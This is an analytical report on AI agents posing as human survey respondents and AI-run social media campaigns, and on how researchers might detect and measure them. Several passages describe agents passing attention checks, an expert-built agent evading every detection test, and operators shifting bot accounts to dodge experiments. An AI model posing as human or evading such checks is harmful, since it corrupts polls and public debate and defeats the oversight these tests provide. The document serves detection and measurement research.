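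Westwood tested the agent on 20 published attention checks, such as instructions to pick a particular option. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed anything impossible, such as having visited the moon. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. Westwood ran these trials without the program that imitates typing, to save time, so they show that the agent's answers look human but not that its behaviour does.

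When Westwood told the agent to favour Republicans, its support for the party's 2028 candidate rose from 38% to 97%, while the party loyalties it reported hardly changed. He then calculated how many such responses would have changed the results of seven national polls, averaging 1,599 respondents each, from the last week of the 2024 election. Between 10 and 52 would have changed which candidate was ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

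The smaller numbers are less alarming than they sound, because a 1-point lead in a poll of 1,600 people is already a statistical tie. That lead is only 16 people, so 17 false responses reverse it. The larger numbers, about 3–6% of the sample, are more worrying because they would create a lead that looked real.

### How false answers distort studies of influence

In an ordinary poll, the error depends on how many respondents are machines and what they answer:

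$$\text{measured share}=(1-m)\,p+m\,q$$

Here $m$ is the share of respondents that are machines, $p$ is the share of people who believe a claim, and $q$ is the share of machines that report believing it. If 20% of people believe the referendum claim and 2% of respondents are machines that all report believing it, the poll will show 21.6%. This 1.6-point error is five times the average effect of the large campaign in the earlier illustration. If the machines joined only after the campaign began, they would look like people the campaign had persuaded.

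Surveys that ask people whether they have met bots can be more misleading. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents, 7% of whom answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. Many were probably people rushing to get paid. Suppose 5% of a sample answers "yes" to everything. Among the rest, 10% report meeting bots and 20% believe a false claim, and the two are unrelated. The survey will find that 48% of respondents who report meeting bots believe the claim, compared with 20% of everyone else.

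Randomised experiments are better protected, because machines with fixed answers end up in both groups and only dilute the effect slightly. But a machine that guesses what the researchers expect, and answers accordingly, can inflate the effect. Westwood gave the agent an experiment about support for an American military strike on either a democracy or a non-democracy. The agent usually guessed the hypothesis, and its support was 34 points higher for striking the non-democracy. That gap was about 24 points larger than the one among people in an earlier experiment. If 6% of participants in a persuasion experiment were machines that shifted by 34 points, and the true effect on people was 5 points, the researchers would measure an effect of 6.7 points.

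### How common machine respondents are

Westwood's agent shows what is possible but doesn't show how often it happens. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who get help from a chatbot, agents that a person sends to a single survey, and agents that maintain their own accounts on a panel. Westwood tested an agent on single surveys. On a well-run panel, it would also need a credible account history and would have to pass checks on its device. This is a fair objection to calling the threat existential, though one author of the reply works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. The reply's complaint that Westwood withheld his code is only partly right, since he published the code that generates answers but withheld the scripts that submit them.

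Unusual behaviour is weak evidence that a respondent is a machine. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected bots in one of their Prolific datasets because of its response times. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* compared the data with results from a similar task done offline and argued that the suspicion was unfounded. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted that the response times did not establish that bots were present, but showed AI agents completing three typical tasks.

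The best measurement so far is by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that people rarely failed but commercial AI agents often failed. One of the five flagged typing that was too fast or too even, and another hid instructions in text that only a machine would read.

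| Respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

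If the tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4% of people everywhere, the true share of agents would range from about 4% on Prolific to 40% on MTurk. But the people tested in person had research assistants with them, while people at home can look up answers or paste them from a chatbot, which could make them fail. The samples are also small, and Prolific's failure rate was not significantly higher than that of the people tested in person.

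A larger study found far fewer agents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents on 10 platforms and detected agents in 11–16% of MTurk responses but no more than 1% elsewhere. Even those MTurk responses looked more like old scripted bots than language models. Prolific funded the study and built its detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people, but Westwood objected that outsiders could not check it.

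The two studies partly disagree because they count different things. Zhang and colleagues' tests can flag a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer, while Prolific's detector looks for agents. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question.

Some survey respondents who are suspected of being bots are people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, on MTurk accounts with a history of poor data. When shown pictures of objects such as an aubergine, 96% of these respondents used the Indian English name ("brinjal") instead of the American one. Litman's team then interviewed suspected bots by video and found people abroad who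 were answering surveys for money.

Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert who knew all their tests to design an agent that could evade them. The final version passed every test it attempted, but it cost $6.23 per survey, compared with a payment of $1, so they conclude that such agents are too expensive to be profitable. This is reassuring about fraud for money, but not about political manipulation, which does not need to make a profit. At that price, the 97 responses at the top of Westwood's range would cost about $600, plus the cost of getting accounts onto the panel. Keeping the tests secret would protect surveys better than relying on the cost of agents, since Zhang and colleagues caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the tests.

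### What the remedies cost and what they miss

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample recruited by post | Recruitment, plus about $11 per completed survey at Pew | People who never join |
| Identity checks | Privacy, and the loss of people who refuse | Who answers after the check |
| Interviews in person | Interviewers' time and travel | Opinions people hide from an interviewer |
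| Matching to voting records | About 2,800 respondents for every 1,000 matched | Unregistered voters, and people who withhold their names |

Recruiting by post removes most of the incentive for fraud. In a Pew Research Center *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, the center's head of methods, estimates that someone with five AI-run accounts on opt-in panels could earn $30,000 a month. Pew recruits by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, and each member has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, so a cheat would earn about $22 a month. A member could still let a chatbot answer, but not hundreds of times.

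Postal recruitment's weakness is low participation. For a survey of 3,488 Americans, Pew Research Center (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3%, counting everyone who declined to join or later dropped out. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education between people who take part and people who don't, but it can't fully correct for an unmeasured difference in how much they trust strangers. The most exposed 1% received most of the Russian posts in 2016, and a sample of this size would include only about 35 people from that group.

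Identity checks establish that a real person opened an account, but Westwood points out that they do not guarantee that the same person completes the survey. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, adds that most companies cannot verify everyone and often recruit outside their verified panel to fill quotas for small groups. NORC sells access to its own panel, and says it has met half of the members in person. Meeting members at recruitment does not show who fills in an online questionnaire a year later, though an interviewer who asks the questions in person can be sure who is answering.

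Matching respondents to voting records made Mercer's sample worse. Only 36% could be matched, and the share who answered "yes" to nearly everything rose from 7% to 12%. About half the sample had refused to give a name and address, and they were more reliable than those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, who may have been someone else. Screening with questions about impossible experiences worked much better, reducing the share to 1%, but Westwood's agent does not claim such experiences. Mercer's survey dates from November 2024, so it provides little evidence about newer agents.

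Voting records are more useful as an outcome measure. They show whether a registered person voted, regardless of how she or her software answers a survey. Researchers could use them to detect a campaign that kept people from voting, but not one that changed only what people believed or whom they voted for.

### What people think about bots

In October 2026, after rumours about Yandex, the Ukrainian site Texty published an article on why people see bots where there are none. It cited research from Indiana University that can be traced to *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023).

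Yan and colleagues recruited 964 people on MTurk and asked them to label 20 Twitter profiles as bots or humans. Half of the profiles were bots, and the participants never learned whether their labels were right. They answered the same questions before and after the task.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of social media accounts that are bots | 31.9% | 37.8% |
| Confidence in recognising bots (1–7) | 4.8 | 4.2 |
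| Bots' influence on other people (1–5) | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Bots' influence on me (1–5) | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Want the strictest restrictions on bots (656 people) | 27.1% | 38.6% |

The initial estimate of 31.9% is well above Twitter's figure of 5% and the 9–15% that researchers had estimated in 2017. Yan and colleagues call it an overestimate and suggest that people generalise from a few memorable examples. It is likely but not certain to be an overestimate, because nobody knows the true share and people use "bot" for anything from spam to fake profiles. Careless respondents on MTurk may also have raised the average. If a fifth of them had moved the slider at random, the others would have averaged about 27%, which is still high.

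The experiment had no control group, so some of the changes may have come from answering the same questions twice. Participants who had just seen 20 profiles and thought half were bots also had a reason to raise their estimates of how common bots are, even though the researchers had chosen the proportion of bots in the set. The finding that people take their opponents for bots comes from earlier work that Yan and colleagues cite, including a 2021 paper by Wischnewski and colleagues, *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!*.

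The answers about influence show why self-reports are poor evidence of it. If participants were typical users and judged accurately, their average rating for themselves would match their average rating for other people, but the two differed by more than a point. Their ratings of bots' influence on themselves also rose within minutes, although looking at 20 profiles could not have changed how much bots had already influenced them. The task probably just made bots seem more important.

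However carefully a survey is worded, people cannot reliably report whether bots changed their beliefs. Someone persuaded by a bot they took for a neighbour will honestly report that no bot has influenced them, while someone who blames bots for a change of mind cannot know what they would have believed without them. A randomised experiment avoids both errors because researchers compare people's opinions without asking what caused them.

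### When suspicion is the effect

Believing that bots are everywhere can change what people think even if the bots persuade nobody. Suppose 1,000 accounts object to a new law and 50 of them are bots. A politician who assumes that 38% are bots will discount 380 objections, at least 330 of them from real people. Supporters of a losing candidate may decide that bots changed the result. Renée DiResta, quoted by Texty, thinks the Yandex story appealed to people partly because it supported a comforting belief that their political opponents are not real.

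People are suspicious of polls too. In a March 2026 Verasight survey cited in *Who Answered This Survey?*, 80% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI bots were answering surveys used for public decisions. Some of those respondents may have been machines, but even if 8.6% were machines that all reported concern, the figure for people would still be 78%. Distrust of polls also has causes other than bots. Neal Rothschild (2026), in *Synthetic everything is warping America*, reported that a polling firm had admitted faking results in two prominent races.

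Yan and colleagues' experiment is evidence that thinking about bots can increase support for regulating them, but it did not measure trust in elections or in other people's opinions. The experiment on news about Russian meddling, with 916 American social media users, is more relevant to trust. But a single story may have little effect on people who have heard such claims for ten years, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to ten years of exposure.

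A full test would also need both genuine posts and bots' posts. Suspicion could protect people from a bot's false claim while making them reject a true claim from a neighbour. If researchers measured only belief in the false claim, a warning that made people distrust everyone would look like a success.

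## Study designs that could measure the effect across a population

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomised people's contact with a real covert campaign and then measured what they believed. Showing propaganda to randomly chosen people would be hard to justify, but a platform could get the same comparison by hiding a campaign's accounts from a random group. This would protect those people and leave everyone else's feed unchanged.

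Three of the designs in the table work this way. A standing panel needs less help from platforms, but it includes an experiment only if researchers add one.

| Design | What it measures | Who could run it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide suspected bots from random users | Effect of seeing those accounts' posts | Platforms; researchers with a browser extension, on a small scale | Misses effects that arrive through friends or rankings |
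| Hide them from random communities | The same effect plus its spread within a community | Platforms | Too few communities, and contact between them |
| Remove networks in random order | Effect of a campaign ending sooner rather than later | Platforms | Beliefs outlast the posts, and operators open new accounts |
| Standing panel with donated feeds and repeated surveys | What people saw and how their opinions changed | Universities and survey organisations | Confounding, and members who differ from other people |

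### Hiding accounts from random users

Suppose a platform suspects that 1,000 accounts belong to one campaign. It picks users at random and stops showing them anything those accounts post, including replies and search results. Two months later, it asks these users and an equal number of others whether they believe the campaign's claim about the referendum. If 21% of the users who couldn't see the posts believe it and 22% of the others do, the posts raised belief by 1 percentage point, averaged over everyone in the group that could see them.

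Part of that one-point drop may have nothing to do with bots, because some accounts on the list will belong to people and other posts will replace the hidden ones. The platform could measure this with a third group of users, hiding from them 1,000 ordinary accounts that post about politics as often as the suspected ones. If that lowers belief by 0.6 points, only 0.4 points of the original drop are specific to the suspected accounts.

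Accounts missing from the list stay visible to everyone, so a result of zero would not rule out an effect from AI-run accounts that the platform mistook for people.

Hiding posts also leaves the bots' likes in place. The platform could recalculate the protected users' feeds as if the bots had never liked or followed anything, but this would remove only the bots' direct effect on the feeds. If 200 likes from bots brought a post 5,000 real viewers, the likes from those viewers would still count toward its ranking.

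Researchers can run a small version of such a study without the platform's help, using a browser extension like the one that moved hostile posts up and down people's X feeds in 2024. They would need their own list of suspected accounts, and the extension cannot change what a phone app shows.

### Hiding accounts from whole communities

A protected user may still hear the claim from her unprotected brother. If the platform protects whole communities, such as towns or clusters of users who interact mainly with each other, most such pairs end up in the same group. Comparing protected and unprotected communities then comes close to measuring the total effect, which is the difference between a place with the campaign and the same place without it.

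Communities always have some contact with outsiders, though. Suppose 30% of each person's contacts are outside her community and the platform protects half of all communities. About 85% of a protected person's contacts are protected too, compared with 15% of an unprotected person's. The two groups differ by 70 percentage points instead of 100, so the experiment would measure about 70% of whatever effect travels through contacts, assuming that effect is proportional to the share of contacts who are protected.

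Researchers can separate the direct effect from the spread by randomising in two stages. The platform hides the accounts from nobody in some communities, from everybody in others, and from a random half of the people in the rest. The results might look like this:

| Community | Person | Share who believe the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody protected | Unprotected | 22.0% |
| Half protected | Unprotected | 21.4% |
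| Half protected | Protected | 20.9% |
| Everybody protected | Protected | 20.2% |

In the half-protected communities, protection lowers belief by 0.5 points. An experiment on individual users would have found only this effect. Unprotected people in these communities also believe the claim 0.6 points less often than people in communities without protection, and the two groups differ only in that half of the first group's neighbours stopped seeing the bots. The total effect is 1.8 points.

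Even this design misses the effect of anything that reaches every community equally, such as a national news story that quotes one of the bots or a nationwide trending list.

### Removing networks in random order

Platforms already take down networks in batches, so they could randomise the order. Suppose a platform has found 40 networks and randomly picks a date within the next 12 weeks to remove each one. In any week, researchers can compare people who used to see a network that has been removed with people who still see one that hasn't. The week's news affects both groups, and random removal dates can coincide with events only by chance, whereas the strikes on Yandex were themselves the main news.

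The experiment measures what happens when posts stop, so it can miss a lasting effect. If a campaign convinced people in June and they still believe the claim in September, removing the accounts in September changes nothing, and the estimated effect is zero. Platforms would learn more by randomly choosing which new networks to remove on the day they find them and which to remove a month later. Operators may also return with new accounts within days, in which case the experiment measures only a short interruption.

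Leaving a known network online for a month is difficult to defend, particularly before an election. But if reviewers have more cases than they can handle, some networks have to wait, and choosing the order by lot does not lengthen the average wait. A platform could deal with the most dangerous networks first and randomise the order of the rest, though the result would then apply only to the randomised networks.

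A related design, the switchback, turns a treatment on and off for everybody at random times. Companies can use it for outcomes that reset quickly, such as clicks. It works poorly for beliefs, because somebody who accepts a claim while the bots are visible will probably still accept it a week after the bots are hidden.

### Panels that donate their feeds

Members of a standing panel would install software that saves the posts on their screens, and answer the same survey about once a month. When a platform names the accounts behind a campaign a year later, researchers could look up who had seen their posts and when, even if they hadn't known about the campaign while it was running. The 2016 panel happened to allow a similar analysis, but its researchers knew only which posts could have appeared in people's timelines.

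Better records of exposure do not remove confounding, since people who see more of a campaign's posts still differ in other ways from people who see fewer. The panel is most useful when combined with an experiment. If a platform hides the accounts from randomly chosen users, researchers can use the panel to check independently that the accounts disappeared from the right feeds, and to measure beliefs without relying on the platform's own survey.

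Recruiting members is the hardest part. Only about a quarter of the people in the Brazilian survey supplied a real Twitter name, and a whole feed is more to ask for. Members would also have to prove that they are human at every survey, for the same reasons as in any online panel.

### How many people an experiment needs

The size of each group depends on the smallest effect that researchers want to detect:

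$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the effect in standard deviations (SD). The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists.

| Effect | People per group | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 392 | The bound that the 2016 panel study used for Russian posts |
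| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | A quarter of that bound |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | The effect of targeted issue ads in a large field experiment |

These numbers assume that everybody in the unprotected group encounters the bots. If only 10% do, an effect of 0.05 SD on those people averages 0.005 SD over the group, and detecting it takes about 628,000 people per group, 100 times as many as if everybody did. At the $11 that Pew pays for each completed survey, surveying both groups once would cost about $14 million, not including recruitment.

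Platforms can avoid most of this cost by recording when a suspected account's post is about to appear in someone's feed, whether or not they then hide it. Protected and unprotected users are treated the same until that moment, so researchers can survey only the people who reached it. They would again need only 6,300 people per group, at a total cost of about $140,000. This works only for direct contact, since the survey would leave out someone who only heard the claim from his sister.

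Asking people about their beliefs beforehand also reduces the required sample. If their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones reduces it by 64%, from 628,000 to about 226,000.

Randomising communities pushes the numbers up, because people in the same place resemble each other. They read the same local news and live through the same factory closure, so 1,000 answers from one town contain less information than 1,000 answers from all over the country. If researchers question $m$ people per community, they have to multiply the sample by

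$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between communities. With 1,000 people in each and a $\rho$ of just 0.01, the multiplier is about 11. Detecting 0.05 SD would then take about 69,000 people per group, in 69 communities.

Surveying more people in each community soon adds little precision. However many people answer, each group needs at least $15.7\rho/d^2$ communities, where $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation and $d$ is the effect in SD. With $\rho = 0.01$, that is 63 communities for an effect of 0.05 SD and 1,570 for 0.01 SD. A country with 50 regions could not reliably detect an average effect below about 0.08 SD even if every inhabitant took part. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would make smaller effects detectable, because it removes stable differences between regions.

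Some effects are too small for any experiment to detect. In the earlier illustration of AI-run campaigns, the large campaign raised support by 0.3 points on average. If opinion is evenly split, that is 0.006 SD, and an experiment would need about 436,000 people per group to detect it. Detecting the small campaign's 0.012-point effect would require about 270 million people per group, but the country has only 5 million voters. Researchers could estimate such an effect only by measuring reach, engagement and persuasion separately and multiplying them, and the estimate would be no more reliable than the least reliable of those measurements.

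### Estimating effects on people without knowing who is human

Survey researchers can check that their respondents are human, but platforms usually measure an experiment's results by account activity, and some of those accounts are bots. In *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (March 2026), Overman, Shirani and Bayati proposed a way to estimate a treatment's effect on the humans alone, without identifying them or knowing who interacts with whom.

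The method first uses a classifier to estimate the probability that each account is human. Among 1,000 accounts with a probability of 0.8, about 800 should be people, though nobody can be sure which ones. The researchers sort accounts into bands by probability, then form groups within each band that differ in how often they received the treatment. The resulting groups vary in both their share of humans and their exposure.

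They then fit one equation to the average outcomes of all the groups over time. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

$$Y_{S,t}=\delta_H q_S+\delta_A(1-q_S)+\left[\tau_H q_S+\tau_A(1-q_S)\right]\pi_{S,t}+a\,\pi_t+b\,Y_{t-1}+g\,\pi_t Y_{t-1}$$

$Y_{S,t}$ is the average outcome in group $S$ at time $t$, $q_S$ is the group's expected share of humans, and $\pi_{S,t}$ is the share of the group that is treated. The $\delta$ terms are the usual outcomes for humans ($H$) and AI accounts ($A$), and the $\tau$ terms are the direct effects of treatment on each. The last three terms represent influence between accounts, which depends on the share of the whole platform that is treated, $\pi_t$, and on the platform's average outcome one step earlier, $Y_{t-1}$.

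Finally, the researchers use the fitted equation to project outcomes in two scenarios, one in which every account receives the treatment and one in which none does. Both scenarios keep the platform's mixture of humans and bots, but the researchers set $q_S$ to 1 to calculate the outcome for humans. The estimated effect is the difference between the two projections.

An example shows why the grouping works. Suppose a treatment raises an outcome by 0.505 among humans and lowers it by 0.418 among bots, and accounts don't influence each other. The average outcome rises by 0.32 in a group that is 80% human and falls by 0.23 in a group that is 20% human. Each extra 10 percentage points of humans adds about 0.09 to the change, so a line through the two groups reaches 0.505, the effect among humans, at 100% human.

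Overman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated dating platform with 100 simulated humans and 100 bots. In each round, every user saw four discussion threads and could reply to, like or skip each one. The outcome was the number of threads the user did not skip. The treatment replaced one thread with a sponsored story about a couple who had met on the platform. After a warm-up, the share of users who received it rose from 20% to 50% to 80% over 12 rounds. To find the true effect, the researchers also ran the simulation with everybody treated and with nobody treated. They repeated everything ten times.

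| Quantity | Effect on threads engaged with |
|---|---|
| True effect on humans | +0.505 |
| True effect on bots | −0.418 |
| True average over all accounts | +0.043 |
| Treated accounts compared with untreated ones | −0.022 |
| Same comparison among probable humans | −0.028 |
| Earlier model of influence between accounts, ignoring type | +0.022 |
| New method, least distinct scores | +0.605 |
| New method, intermediate scores | +0.475 |
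| New method, most distinct scores | +0.389 |

Because the effects on humans and bots nearly cancelled out, ordinary estimates were close to zero. The new method's estimates were reasonably close to the truth with all three sets of scores.

However, cancellation cannot be the whole explanation, because the ordinary comparison also failed among probable humans, even though the classifier had misjudged no more than about 8% of accounts. Seeing the story in a given round seems to have made little difference to what a person did in that round. Most of the effect on humans probably built up over earlier rounds or came through other users' posts, and a comparison within one round misses both. Removing suspected bots from the data would therefore not have corrected the ordinary estimate.

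### Testing the method's assumptions

The method needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that 70% of the accounts with a score of 0.7 are human. The simulation's scores were not calibrated. In the least distinct set, the formula that generated the scores implies that about 97% of accounts at 0.7 were human. Scores that are too close to 0.5 inflate the estimate. In the two-group example, if the classifier rated the groups as 70% and 30% human when they were actually 80% and 20%, the line would reach 0.74 at 100% human instead of 0.505.

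Overman and colleagues attribute the differences between their three estimates to a trade-off: noisier scores make humans and bots harder to tell apart, but also create groups with more varied compositions. Calibration may also be part of the reason. All three sets of scores were too cautious, yet the most distinct set gave an estimate that was too low, so some other error must have pulled it down. The good result with the intermediate scores may be partly due to two errors cancelling. Researchers would also struggle to calibrate the scores on a real platform, because they would need a representative sample of accounts with known operators.

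Another assumption is that every account is either human or automated and stays that way. But operators buy and hijack people's old accounts and turn them into bots, and a person who uses a model to write half her posts doesn't fit either type.

The equation also treats the platform's users as evenly mixed, but in 2016, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian posts. The fitted equation also gives humans and bots the same response to other accounts, although the paper's assumptions allow their responses to differ. If people copy each other and scripted bots copy nobody, the projection may underestimate how much an effect spreads among people.

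The "humans" are the least realistic part of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all 200 users. Its instructions described the humans as generally optimistic and motivated by success stories, and the bots as jaded and inclined to find positive posts naive, so the prompts largely determined that the two groups would react in opposite ways. Bots on a real platform might ignore such a message. The true average would then be about 0.25, half the effect on humans, and much easier to notice. The simulation shows that the method can work when a platform behaves roughly as the equation requires, but it provides no evidence about how real people respond.

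The experiment also did not measure the influence of bots, because the treatment was a message from the platform and the outcome was engagement. To estimate how bots affect people's beliefs, researchers would have to randomise contact with bots, for example by hiding every account with a human probability below 0.2 for a random group of users, and then measure beliefs. If they surveyed verified people, they would already know who was human and would not need this method. The method would be more useful for a quick poll inside an app, which bots could also answer.

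### Who holds the data

A full study needs three kinds of data, and nobody has all three. Platforms have records of what appeared on each user's screen and which accounts shared a device. AI companies have the prompts behind some of the posts. Survey researchers have data on what people believe.

Outside researchers can see less of the platforms' data now than they could in 2022. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts (Boutopoulou 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce spent a year on the problem and concluded, in a report with Boutopoulou as lead author, that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

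The strongest legal right to such data is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act. It covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including those of Meta, X and TikTok. The European Commission added Reddit in August 2026, and ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to elections and civic debate, so a study of how bots influence voters should qualify.

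Article 40 gives researchers two routes to platform data. For public data, such as posts that anyone can read, they apply to the platform directly. For non-public data, such as records of who saw a post, they apply to a national regulator. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides on most of these applications because most of the large platforms have their European base in Ireland. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven criteria for access to non-public data, including affiliation with a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, adequate data security and a commitment to publish the results free of charge.

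The regulator has 80 working days to send the platform a formal request or explain why it will not, though it can extend this deadline, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). The platform can ask for changes to the request, for example because the data do not exist. Commercial secrecy can lead to tighter conditions, such as requiring researchers to analyse the data in a secure environment without taking a copy, but it is not an automatic reason to refuse.

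The route to non-public data opened in October 2025 and had produced very little a year later. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is a team's account of applying for TikTok data on the first day, 28 October 2025. The team was refused on 19 February 2026 because it had failed on five of the seven counts, even though two members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that by May researchers had filed almost 50 requests and nobody had obtained any data.

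*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS, reports that regulators had still approved none by mid-September. Some national regulators are only starting to prepare. Slovenia's regulator planned to introduce researchers to the rules on 2 December 2026 and write guidelines in 2027, according to an announcement in *AKOS* (Hunsky, 2026).

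The public route works better but unevenly. The Commission found that X had broken the law by restricting who could apply, delaying reviews, setting tight quotas and blocking independent data collection. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision also means that platforms cannot use their terms of service to ban scraping, the automatic copying of public pages. In October 2025 the Commission also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over public data. Even perfect access to public posts would show only what bots wrote, because the records of who saw the posts are not public.

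Article 40 is also only a right to data, so researchers cannot use it to make a platform run an experiment, but it might give them access to data from experiments that platforms have already run. Platforms constantly test new features on random samples of users, and Bruns reports that researchers asked for data from these tests. If a platform tried a stricter bot filter on some users before introducing it for everyone, it carried out the first design in the table except for the survey. Researchers could learn how much the filter changed people's feeds and activity, which would at least put an upper limit on direct exposure to the accounts it caught.

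### The proposed AI Influence Observatory

In Science in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues proposed an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, non-governmental organisations and international institutions. It would set common standards of evidence, give vetted researchers protected environments for working on sensitive data, and publish verified reports on campaigns. Journalists and whistleblowers would add to the technical evidence. Regulators could base decisions on the reports, but the observatory itself could not punish anyone.

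Such an intermediary could solve part of the data problem, because platforms and AI companies might give it records that they would not give each other. Common definitions would also make studies easier to compare.

As described, though, the observatory would mostly document campaigns, and its reports would have the same limits as the incident reports companies already publish. To measure influence, it would also need a standing panel and an agreement with platforms, made before anyone knew the results, to randomise some removals.

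That agreement would conflict with another of the proposals. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. If the platform did so during an experiment, the unprotected users could find out which accounts to distrust, and the operators would know they had been noticed. A delay of a few weeks, fixed in advance and checked by an outside body, would be a reasonable compromise outside election campaigns.

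### Privacy, control and operators who adapt

A donated feed contains posts by friends who never agreed to take part, and it can reveal the donor's politics, health or sexuality. Removing names does little to protect donors when few people have seen the same combination of posts. Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping only the data they need, such as how many of a campaign's posts each panel member saw and on what dates. But if a platform exposed another campaign a year later, they could not check who had seen its posts, and being able to do that is one of the main reasons for having a panel.

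Linking a platform's records to survey answers also requires consent, and people who agree may be more trusting than people who refuse. If trusting people are easier to persuade, the experiment will overstate the average effect across the population. Randomisation does not correct this, because it only makes the two groups of volunteers similar to each other.

Only platforms can run the designs that measure the most, and they have an interest in the result. A finding that bots on a platform changed many minds would invite lawsuits and regulation. Schroeder and colleagues add that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. A company could get a reassuring result without falsifying anything, by hiding only the most obvious spam accounts or running the experiment in a quiet month. An outside body should therefore draw the random groups, approve the list of accounts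 to hide and publish the planned analysis before the experiment starts. The company should also give up any right to stop publication.

Operators can bias an experiment without knowing it exists. Suppose a platform hides a campaign from half of all communities. The operator sees views collapse there and moves every account to the other half, which doubles exposure in those communities. If the effect is proportional to exposure, the comparison will show twice the effect the campaign would have had without the experiment. AI agents that track their own engagement could make this adjustment within hours.

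A platform could avoid this by hiding the accounts from only 1% of users, individually chosen at random, because a 1% fall in views would be hard to distinguish from normal daily variation. Such an experiment cannot measure how beliefs spread from person to person, but it could run indefinitely to measure direct effects. In a country with 50 million users, the protected group would have 500,000 members. If a tenth of them would otherwise have encountered a suspected bot, 50,000 people would be eligible for the survey. To detect an effect of 0.05 SD, the platform would need answers from about one in eight of them and from the same number of unprotected users.

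Repeating the survey every few months would show whether the gap between the groups was growing, which would test the prediction that AI-run accounts shift opinion slowly. It would also keep the estimate current as operators changed their models and tactics. However, the platform would have to keep updating the list of hidden accounts, and a shrinking gap could mean either that bots had become less persuasive or that they had become harder to detect. Hand-checking a random sample of the accounts that people in the unprotected group had talked to would help distinguish between these explanations, provided the checkers could still recognise AI-run accounts.
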